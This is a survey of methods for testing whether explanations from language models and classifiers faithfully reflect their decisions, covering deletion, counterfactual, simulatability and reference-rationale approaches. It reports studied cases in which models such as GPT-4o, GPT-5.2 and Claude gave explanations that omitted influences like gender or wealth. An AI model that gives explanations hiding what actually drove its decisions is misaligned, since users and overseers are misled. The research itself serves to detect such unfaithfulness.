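A tester can avoid producing broken text instead of training a model to cope with it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh blank out the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest and have a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text that favours another label. If the decision doesn't change, they blank out another 10%, up to half the text. The attribution method that needs the fewest replacements to change the decision counts as the most faithful. For the general-purpose Gemma, 1% to 11% of the edited sentences were abnormal. However, replacing "good" with "awful" adds new evidence as well as removing the old, so the test no longer measures the effect of removal alone.

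In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) fill the gaps left by deleted words with words drawn at random from other texts, excluding any that would suggest a label. They then compare the rationale with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats at preserving the model's prediction, so a useless rationale should win about half the time.

For example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. The rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, so the rationale preserves (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the text's effect and wins 92% of its comparisons. Replacing the other words instead, which gives "gorgeous a seductive an", lowers the probability to 0.61, so the rationale preserves only 39% of the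 effect and wins 68% of its comparisons.

In experiments on seven language models and four tasks, the choice between deleting and replacing words sometimes reversed the result. For the attention weights of one Llama model on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, while for a Qwen model on the same task it was 77% with both. With deletion, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both techniques and treating any gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation.

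Their validation is thin. They examined four cases in which an attribution method had highlighted "a" instead of a word like "gorgeous", and both techniques gave a win rate of 0%. Treating these cases as failures assumes that the model used the word a person would have used. They also report win rates above 77% on both techniques for some "genuinely faithful" explanations, but give no separate evidence that those explanations were faithful. Zheng and colleagues' added noise is a stronger check because it makes an explanation worse regardless of what the model relied on.

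Another approach, soft deletion, uses each word's attribution score as its probability of staying in the text, so a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods that give high scores when the test rewards keeping important words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. They rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second about 1.0. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to whatever power makes all methods keep the same number of words on average. Squaring the first set of scores produces the second, so the two methods tie after this adjustment.

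### Human rationales under the same tests

Researchers often use human rationales as the standard for judging a model's explanations, so Carton and colleagues tested the human rationales themselves by deleting them. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate, and deleting the human rationale lowered its confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. Deletion had much less effect on the simplest models.

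On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler, less accurate models. RoBERTa, the most accurate model, depended more on the highlighted words, but it also lost more confidence when it saw only those words. Its accuracy levelled off after about one pass through the training data, while both scores continued to fluctuate, even after the correction for empty inputs.

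A human rationale may score low because the person left out something the model needed. In one fact-checking example, the rationale omitted the title of the album that the claim was about. The score may also be low because the model relies on words that a person would consider irrelevant, or because it handles fragments badly.

To test whether the unfamiliar format was to blame, Carton and colleagues trained new models only on the human rationales. On four of the six datasets, these models labelled rationales more accurately than models trained on full texts did, with the clearest gain on sentence pairs. Some of the apparent insufficiency had therefore come from the format. Lower confidence also didn't always mean lower accuracy. On a reading-comprehension dataset, a model trained on full texts was about 0.15 less confident when given only the human rationales, but its answers were more accurate.

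## Testing written explanations by changing the case

A tester can delete highlighted words from the input, but the words of a written explanation usually don't appear there. If a model labels the Boston to Denver question "meal" and explains that the passenger is asking about food, the tester can't delete "food" because the question doesn't contain it. The tester can instead change the question and check whether the model's new decisions match what the explanation implies. If the explanation is right, replacing "meal options" with "departure times" should change the label, and replacing Denver with Dallas should not.

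Researchers call the changed version a counterfactual. Some tests insert a single word. Others change one fact, such as a person's age, or use a related case that differs in several details.

### Inserting a word

Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, then ran the model again. They recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation contained the inserted word or another form of it. Most random insertions produce strange sentences, so they had a language model rate how natural each one sounded and kept the top 5%, which left 20,000 insertions for each of three common-sense datasets.

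One item paired a sentence about a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum with the claim "A teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip". Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from Alibaba, judged that the sentence neither supported nor contradicted the claim. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model changed its answer to "contradiction" and mentioned the added word in its explanation, which was that being quiet conflicts with exultant enjoyment.

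In another item, the model had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It was 99.8% confident that the text didn't give enough information to tell. After the researchers described a building in the text as "greyish", it became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation cited only the sweeping. A reader would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, because few people would suspect that the colour of a building had affected the answer.

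Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Decision unchanged | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

An earlier version of the test, which Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, uses only the top row. The explanations mentioned 15 of the 20 influential words, so the model would score 75%. But a model that repeated its whole input as its explanation would mention all 20 and score 100%, without showing the reader which words mattered.

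Siegel and colleagues' phi-CCT (phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test) uses all four cells. It is the correlation between two yes/no records, whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. For a table with 15 and 5 in the top row and 20 and 60 in the bottom row, the formula gives:

phi-CCT = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

A score of 1 means the explanations mentioned every influential word and no others. A score of 0 means mentions were unrelated to influence, and a negative score means the explanations were more likely to mention words that didn't matter than words that did.

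If the model repeats its whole input, the "not mentioned" column is empty and the numerator is 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The denominator is also zero, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but the model gets no credit either way. If a model mentioned a random half of the inserted words, the top row would typically be 10 and 10 and the bottom row 40 and 40, which gives a correlation of 0. To score above zero, a model must mention influential words at a higher rate than other words, as in the example, where the rates are 75% and 25%.

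The phi-CCT simplifies an earlier correlation test that also used the size of the change in the model's probabilities. The two tests' results agree closely, with an R² of 0.92 across models, datasets and prompts. The phi-CCT needs only the model's final answers, so testers can use it on commercial models that don't provide probabilities.

The score depends heavily on how often insertions change the model's decision. In one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's. If explanations still mentioned 75% of influential words and 25% of the others, the correlation at that frequency would be 0.13 instead of 0.42. A model that mentioned only 50% of influential words and 2% of the others would score 0.35. The test therefore favors short explanations when influential words are rare, and Qwen did score higher when asked for concise ones.

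To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot the rate at which it mentions influential words against the rate at which it mentions other words, and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions don't indicate which words were influential, and 1 is perfect. A single point on the curve, with rates of 75% for influential words and 25% for the others, would give an area of 0.75 no matter how rare the influential words were.

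Neither score accounts for how an explanation uses a word. An explanation that dismissed "greyish" as irrelevant would count as mentioning it, while one that cited "the building's colour" would not. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on the test could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since the test never inserts anything else. Because the test examines only inserted words, it can't show whether an explanation misrepresents the influence of information already in the question.

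### Comparing what mattered with what the model cited

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested models' explanations by changing details of the case. In one example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills but never gender.

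Their method turns comparisons like this into a score. A concept is a piece of information in the question that could have been different, such as the candidates' genders. The procedure has six steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into broad categories, such as identity and behaviour.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change or remove one concept, leaving the rest as it was, and repeats this for each concept.
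3. The tested model answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers estimate each concept's causal effect from how far the rewriting shifted the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one implies were influential. The share that imply a concept mattered is its explanation-implied effect.
6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts.

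The causal effect in step 4 is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of p′(y) × ln(p′(y)/p(y)) over all answers y, averaged over the rewritten versions, where p(y) is the share of runs in which the model gave answer y to the original question and p′(y) is the share after rewriting. It is zero if the shares don't change. For the nursing candidates, the causal effect of gender was 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the explanation-implied effect was 0.

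Fifty answers are a small sample, and some questions have only three concepts, so scores for single questions are noisy. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical method that uses data from the other questions to help estimate each one. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, although they may change the answers in different directions. For example, if gender affects the tested model's answer to one hiring question, it probably affects the answers to others.

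They tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true score with 90% probability under the statistical model:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
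| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The individual questions are more informative because they show which reasons the explanations left out.

One social-bias question asked which of two men helping with a bake sale was generally incompetent. One man was low-income and asked for help with the measurements, while the other was rich and double-checked the oven temperature. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. All its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of only 0.03. None mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help.

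GPT-4o's caution therefore depended on the mention of wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements. "Undetermined" was arguably the best answer, but the model gave a false explanation for choosing it. The only other concept, the activity the men had signed up for, had an effect of 0.03, and the model's explanations never mentioned it. These three concepts alone would give a correlation of −0.50. The pooled estimate is −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28.

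GPT-3.5 also usually answered "undetermined", but it was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when the researchers made him the rich one. Its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth. Across the dataset, GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of caution. Matton and colleagues point out that hiding bias may do more harm, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher score.

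For the medical questions, the researchers removed information rather than altering it, because a small change to a test result can have subtle clinical implications. One question asked about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Removing the description of her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

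GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when rewriting questions or judging explanations. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, and changing one detail at a time can produce impossible cases. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to breast cancer records, one rewritten patient was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

### Predicting decisions on related cases

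Another way to test explanations is to slip a hint into the question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X". If the model switches to X without mentioning the professor, the tester counts its explanation as unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, reports that this no longer works well because newer models ignore such hints. Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Many explanations that failed the hint test, including more than half for some models, were rated faithful on other tests.

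Mayne and colleagues' alternative relies on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's decisions on other inputs. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. An observer should then expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled the observer.

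The observer predicts the model's decisions with and without its explanations. Normalized Simulatability Gain is then:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Accuracy here is the share of the model's decisions that the observer predicts correctly, whether or not those decisions are right. If explanations raise it from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminate 30% of the observer's errors. The same rise of 0.06 from 0.50 would give a gain of 0.12. A negative gain means the observer did worse with the explanations.

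Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets covering three medical conditions, staff departures, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They turned each record into a short description and asked the models for a yes/no decision and an explanation. For all but the dilemmas, the related case was another real record that differed in at most two details. Using real records ruled out impossible patients. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five other language model runs served as observers for every pair.

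Explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models, reducing the observers' errors by 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a 35% reduction in errors. Even perfect explanations could not eliminate every error, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that this limits the reduction to 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual reduction was about 35% for both, so inconsistent answers account for less than half of the remaining errors.

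Gemma 3 4B had the largest gain, although it answered only 53% of the questions correctly in the six datasets with known answers. Its explanations helped predict its decisions, even though those decisions were little better than guesses.

Gains also varied by subject, from an average of 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B produced a gain of −30%, so observers would have done better without them.

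In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue ahead into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and defended the first on the principle of not actively causing harm. Both models spared the women each time, but neither explanation cited gender.

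The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers predict the wrong decision after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

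In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. There is therefore no sign in the data that models generally hide the influence of protected characteristics. Some individual cases are still troubling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned over $50,000, then reversed its answer when she was described as black and divorced instead. The explanation for its first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both details changed together, it's impossible to tell from this pair which of them mattered.

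### Can an explanation predict decisions without describing how they were made?

An explanation can be wrong about a model's mechanism and still be useful for prediction whenever the described method and the real one give the same answers. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which didn't match the method that researchers had traced inside it. But an observer who believed Claude's description would correctly predict its answers to similar sums.

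Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness by a model's decision-making criteria, meaning which facts would change its answer and how. They compare explanations to LIME, which is also meant to predict a model's outputs rather than reproduce its calculations. Claude's account of the sum does well by this standard. Such an explanation may be enough for a user who wants to know how a loan model would treat a slightly different applicant, but a researcher looking for a fault inside the model would need more.

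A narrower objection is that any plausible text might help the observer. One experiment tested this by swapping explanations between model families. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than the replacements did, which suggests that the benefit does not come only from plausible text.

When asked whether a new saleswoman was likely to leave her job, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered yes. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. In the related case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no, but Claude still answered yes. All five observers predicted each model's answer in the related case correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

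The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced a gain of 35.9%, and the replacements produced 31.7%. In all five families, replacements produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it didn't require information available only to the model.

Some of the gain came from reducing the observers' tendency to predict a change in the model's answer when there was none. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they made this error 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. A convincing defence of the original answer could have this effect whoever wrote it, which may be one reason the replacements worked so well. The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. It was about 34% with Qwen 3 32B and 23% with the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash, so scores are comparable only when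 the observers are the same.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the remaining advantage may exist because models can observe their own reasoning, or because they learned facts about their own behaviour during training. A person might similarly predict that they will order coffee without knowing why they want it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires looking inside the model. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) used activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They measured how consistently the same activity contributed to the answer and to the explanation. This comes closer to testing mechanism than prediction does, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models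 don't have.

### Testing the tests on models with known reasons

To check whether a faithfulness test works, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by editing what models treat as true. They edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer, then asked both whether she is a singer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

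A good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which this happens the test's diagnosticity. Ties count as half, so random scores would give 0.5. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, they supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the matching explanations themselves.

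| Test | What the tester does | Diagnosticity across models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the fall in confidence | 0.561 to 0.893 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short and measures the fall in confidence | 0.435 to 0.859 |
| Adding Mistakes | Puts errors into the reasoning and measures the fall in confidence | 0.402 to 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning and checks that confidence holds | 0.385 to 0.556 |
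| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Compares the input words that contributed to the answer and to the reasoning | 0.318 to 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Makes the same comparison for a later explanation | 0.345 to 0.898 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the same answer | 0.499 to 0.512 |

Only Filler Tokens was significantly better than chance for both models on all four tasks. It measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote first. Siegel and colleagues call this causal faithfulness, and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation correctly describes the decision. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, so Filler Tokens can't test such explanations.

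The results varied with the scoring method and the model. Recording only whether Qwen's answer changed, rather than how far its confidence fell, lowered the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens on fact-checking from 0.828 to 0.500. Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP did very well on analogies with Gemma but worse than chance with Qwen.

The analogy results are also the least reliable because the edits often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because the false facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. If an edit failed, the researchers no longer knew the model's true reason.

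Their method can't assess the phi-CCT. It supplies ready-made explanations and needs a score for each, but the phi-CCT needs the model to write a new explanation after every insertion and gives one score for a whole dataset. The concept test in *Walk the Talk?* similarly uses explanations of the rewritten questions and pools its estimates across the dataset.

The poor result for simulatability doesn't count against Normalized Simulatability Gain, because Zaman and Srivastava's observer had to predict the answer to the original question, while Mayne and colleagues' observers predict answers to different questions. "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both make it obvious that the answer to "Is Rihanna a singer?" is no, so the two explanations usually get the same score. Asking "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish them, since the edited copies should give opposite answers,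 but Zaman and Srivastava didn't test this version.

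## Comparing explanations with human and linguistic gold standards

Deleting words or changing a case tests an explanation against the model's behaviour. Many studies instead compare the explanation with a reference, a list of the words that ought to explain the label. People make gold-standard references, while a program makes silver-standard ones by following a rule, and people check a sample. Comparing an explanation with either kind of reference measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

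Developers use references anyway because the comparison takes little effort and gives them a training target. How much the comparison reveals about an explanation depends on the scoring rule and the source of the reference.

### Scoring the overlap

Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that the explanation highlights. Its formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the highlighted and reference word lists.

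Suppose the reference for "Add this item to a playlist" is "add", "item" and "playlist". An explanation that highlights "add", "this" and "playlist" shares two words with it, so its F1 is 4/6 = 0.67. An explanation that highlights every word except "to" shares three words and has a higher F1, 6/8 = 0.75, even though it barely narrows down which words matter.

The overlap score, also called IOU F1 (intersection over union), divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. An explanation counts as a match only if it scores above 0.5, so the three-word explanation narrowly fails with 2/4 and the five-word one passes with 3/5. DeYoung and colleagues apply this test to each highlighted passage and calculate an F1 score from the number of matches.

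Human annotators don't agree perfectly with each other either. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' highlights with the majority's or with existing references, the average token F1 ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking.

F1 also gives credit for matches that occur by chance, especially when the explanation or the reference covers much of the text. Brandl and Eberle (2024) therefore preferred Cohen's kappa in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. Kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

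### Marking the main predicate and its arguments

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya wanted references for about 21,000 utterances from ATIS and SNIPS. Annotating them by hand would have been expensive, so they wrote a grammar-based rule after noticing that the main verb usually gives the action and its object gives the subject matter. For example, "set up an alarm" differs from "delete all the alarms" in its verb and from "set up a meeting" in its object.

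The rule uses a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. It handles "Add this item to a playlist" as follows:

1. Find the main predicate, the word on which the rest of the sentence depends. Here it is "add".
2. Mark the predicate's arguments: its object, its subject if that is a noun, any second verb that completes it, and nouns that a preposition attaches to it. Here they are "item" and "playlist".
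3. Mark any noun that forms a compound with a marked word, such as "television" in "television show", unless it is a name. There are none here.
4. Remove very common words, such as "this", "to" and "a".

The result is "add", "item" and "playlist". The rule needs "playlist" because "Add this item to the grocery" has the same verb and object but different subject matter. The second verb matters in sentences like "I need to fly from Atlanta to Denver", where "fly" identifies the request much better than "need". The rule starts from a predicate instead of a verb because some enquiries, such as "Ground transportation at Baltimore airport", have no verb.

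Slots such as city names don't explain an intent, as the Boston to Denver question illustrated, and they often miss the words that matter. In "which airlines fly from Boston to Washington DC via other cities", they cover the place names but not "airlines", although the intent is "airline". Slots would still have been easier to use as references, because both datasets already mark them. The rule also leaves out adjectives, since a request for the costliest flights has the same intent as one for the cheapest. These exclusions are right only for explaining intents. If the question were why a system had filled the destination slot with Denver, "Denver" would be the obvious word to highlight.

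To check the marked words, Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya drew 200 samples, spread evenly across the intents, and showed only these words to two doctoral candidates in linguistics and a third evaluator with a master's degree in English. For a question about where to watch a particular programme, they saw "watch television show". The evaluators identified the correct intent for 96.3% of the ATIS samples and 97.8% of the SNIPS samples. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three or more people, was 0.67 for ATIS and 0.74 for SNIPS.

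These figures are hard to reconcile if 96.3% is the average for individual evaluators. Pairs of evaluators would then have agreed on at least 92.6% of the ATIS samples, which implies a kappa above 0.9 if the intents were evenly spread. The figures would be consistent if 96.3% were the accuracy of the majority vote and one of the three evaluators often disagreed with the other two.

Some mistakes came from overlapping intents. Given "show Lufthansa flights", two of the three evaluators chose "airline" instead of "flight". Given "find song", all three chose the intent for playing music, but the dataset's label was the intent to search for a creative work.

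The check shows that the marked words are usually sufficient for a person to identify the intent. But the whole sentence would also pass this test, and "playlist" alone might too, so the check doesn't show that a good classifier has to use all the marked words.

### How closely the attributions matched the marks

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya trained five models on each dataset and took the five words with the highest attribution scores as each model's explanation. CNN and LSTM are older types of neural network, and GPT-2 is an early text generator from OpenAI. With integrated gradients, the ATIS results were:

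| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | Overlap score | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 82.3% | 0.232 | 0.06 | −0.068 |
| GPT-2 | 88.5% | 0.234 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| LSTM | 93.2% | 0.234 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| BERT | 97.2% | 0.315 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa | 97.6% | 0.323 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On SNIPS, BERT reached 98.31% accuracy, a token F1 of 0.412 and an overlap score of 0.17.

No model could have reached an F1 of 1, because the explanations always had five words and the references were usually shorter. ATIS references average 4.2 words, so a perfect explanation would score about 2 × 4.2 / (5 + 4.2) = 0.91. SNIPS references average 3.4 words, so the ceiling there is about 0.81. The true ceilings are slightly lower because reference lengths vary. BERT reached about a third of the maximum on ATIS and half on SNIPS. On ATIS, roughly one and a half of its five highlighted words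 were in the reference.

The overlap score is even harder to raise. If all five highlighted words count as one passage, a reference of three or four words matches only when the explanation includes all of them. A two-word reference cannot match, because 2/5 is below the threshold.

The study doesn't report how well randomly chosen words would have matched the references. On an eleven-word utterance like the Boston to Denver question, five random words would include about 1.9 words of a 4.2-word reference, for an F1 of roughly 0.4. Random words would match BERT's score of 0.315 on utterances of 14 or 15 words. If the ATIS utterances are typically shorter than that, BERT's attributions agreed with the references less than random words would have. But Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya found the main predicate among the top five words for 70% to 80% of utterances, compared with the 45% expected by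 chance for eleven words, so the attributions weren't random. The models' explanations seem to have included the predicate fairly reliably but missed most of its arguments.

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya conclude that models that classify well don't do well on plausibility or faithfulness. This fits the level of agreement, which was low even for the best models, but it doesn't show that accuracy and agreement are unrelated. Across the ATIS models, token F1 broadly rises with accuracy, while sufficiency gets worse. However, the CNN, GPT-2 and the LSTM have nearly the same F1 despite accuracies from 82% to 93%, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

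The choice of attribution method also changes the score. With LIME instead of integrated gradients, BERT's F1 on ATIS falls from 0.315 to 0.26, although the model and its decisions are the same. LIME's explanations of BERT scored slightly better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the method that looked more faithful when words were deleted agreed less with the marked words.

### Training a model towards the marked words

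Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya then used the marks in training. A classifier normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its labels are. They added a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ (a_i − t_i)²

Here a_i is the attribution of word *i*, calculated with integrated gradients and averaged over all the intents. The target t_i is 1 if the rule marked the word and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the weight of the second term. For "Add this item to a playlist", the targets are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The loss is higher if "add" has little influence on the model's output or if "this" has a lot.

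Token F1, measured with integrated gradients, rose by up to about 0.03. BERT's score went from 0.315 to 0.346 on ATIS and from 0.412 to 0.432 on SNIPS, while the LSTM's hardly changed on SNIPS. Accuracy on ATIS rose by 3.9 percentage points for the CNN but only 0.4 for BERT. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya suggest that BERT and RoBERTa had less to gain because they had already learned a lot about language in pretraining.

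The loss rewards good scores on the same method that measures the improvement, so a model might learn to produce the desired gradients without changing which words it uses. LIME is a better check because it played no part in the training, and its results also improved, by as much as 4.9 points for RoBERTa on ATIS. The deletion results for BERT were more mixed. Its sufficiency on ATIS improved from 0.11 to 0.06, but its comprehensiveness fell from 0.49 to 0.45, which means it had become slightly less dependent on the highlighted words.

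In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on six datasets to direct their attention to the words in reference rationales. The training didn't always help, and its effect on performance varied with the task and the model. BERT benefited when the test data covered different topics from the training data. The results didn't confirm the researchers' expectation that rationales with good sufficiency scores would help most.

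### What a low score can mean

A low F1 can have three causes, which the score alone cannot distinguish. The explanation may misreport the model, or the model may have relied on the wrong words, as with any poor explanation score. The third cause is specific to comparison with a reference, which may be incomplete or only one of several reasonable answers.

According to *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of evaluation methods, people who treat such a comparison as a test of the explanation assume that a model with accurate predictions follows the intended rationale. That assumption fails for the crane classifier that relies on "now". Anyone who cites BERT's 0.315 as proof that its attributions are unfaithful needs this assumption, and so can't use the result to argue that accurate models often rely on the wrong words.

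Some ATIS errors probably involve odd cues. When a user asked how many types of aircraft there were at Charlotte airport, BERT often chose the intent "airport" instead of "aircraft", and its attributions highlighted "airport". That highlight does not match the intended reason, but it convincingly explains the mistake. After training with the marked words, BERT chose the right intent.

A faithful explanation of a wrong decision should generally disagree with a reference explanation written for the right one. *CAuSE* (2025), which generates written explanations for classifiers of images and text, includes a meme that annotators labelled inoffensive but the classifier labelled offensive. A faithful explanation had to give a reason for "offensive", so it could hardly resemble the human explanation.

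A model may make a correct decision without relying on any particular word. On ATIS, where most enquiries have the intent "flight", a model could score well by answering "flight" unless it found evidence of another intent. The true explanation for a "flight" answer would then be the absence of evidence for any other answer, as it is when the crane classifier outputs RAISE, and any five highlighted words would be misleading.

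The attribution method can also be unreliable. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a speech model on spoken commands for household devices. The copies classified about 99.8% of the commands correctly and nearly always agreed with one another. For each recording, Shen and colleagues took the 20% of the input with the highest attribution scores in each copy and compared it between pairs of copies. The typical overlap was below 60% when they scored the sound in fine detail, but much higher when they scored whole words by silencing one at a time. If a method's highlights change this much between near-identical models, they can't consistently match any reference. However, Shen and colleagues assume that the copies use similar cues, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

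### How annotation choices shape a reference

Human reference explanations depend partly on the instructions annotators received. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators for e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, had to highlight at least one word in each sentence if the second contradicted the first. If the second sentence neither contradicted nor followed from the first, they could highlight words only in the second. A model's explanation that highlighted words in the first sentence of such a pair would score lower against the reference, even if it was faithful.

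Carton and colleagues list two datasets, one for fact-checking and one for reading comprehension, whose reference explanations are whole sentences. An explanation that picked out only the date that refuted a claim would therefore have very low recall. Individual references can also be faulty. Carton and colleagues found one in which only the first of two insults was highlighted.

People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined English social-media posts that three people had checked for hate speech and Portuguese comments that two experts had checked for offensive language. On average, the words that annotators shared made up 0.35 of their combined highlights in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. The English figure is below the 0.5 threshold, so a typical annotator would fail the overlap test against a colleague.

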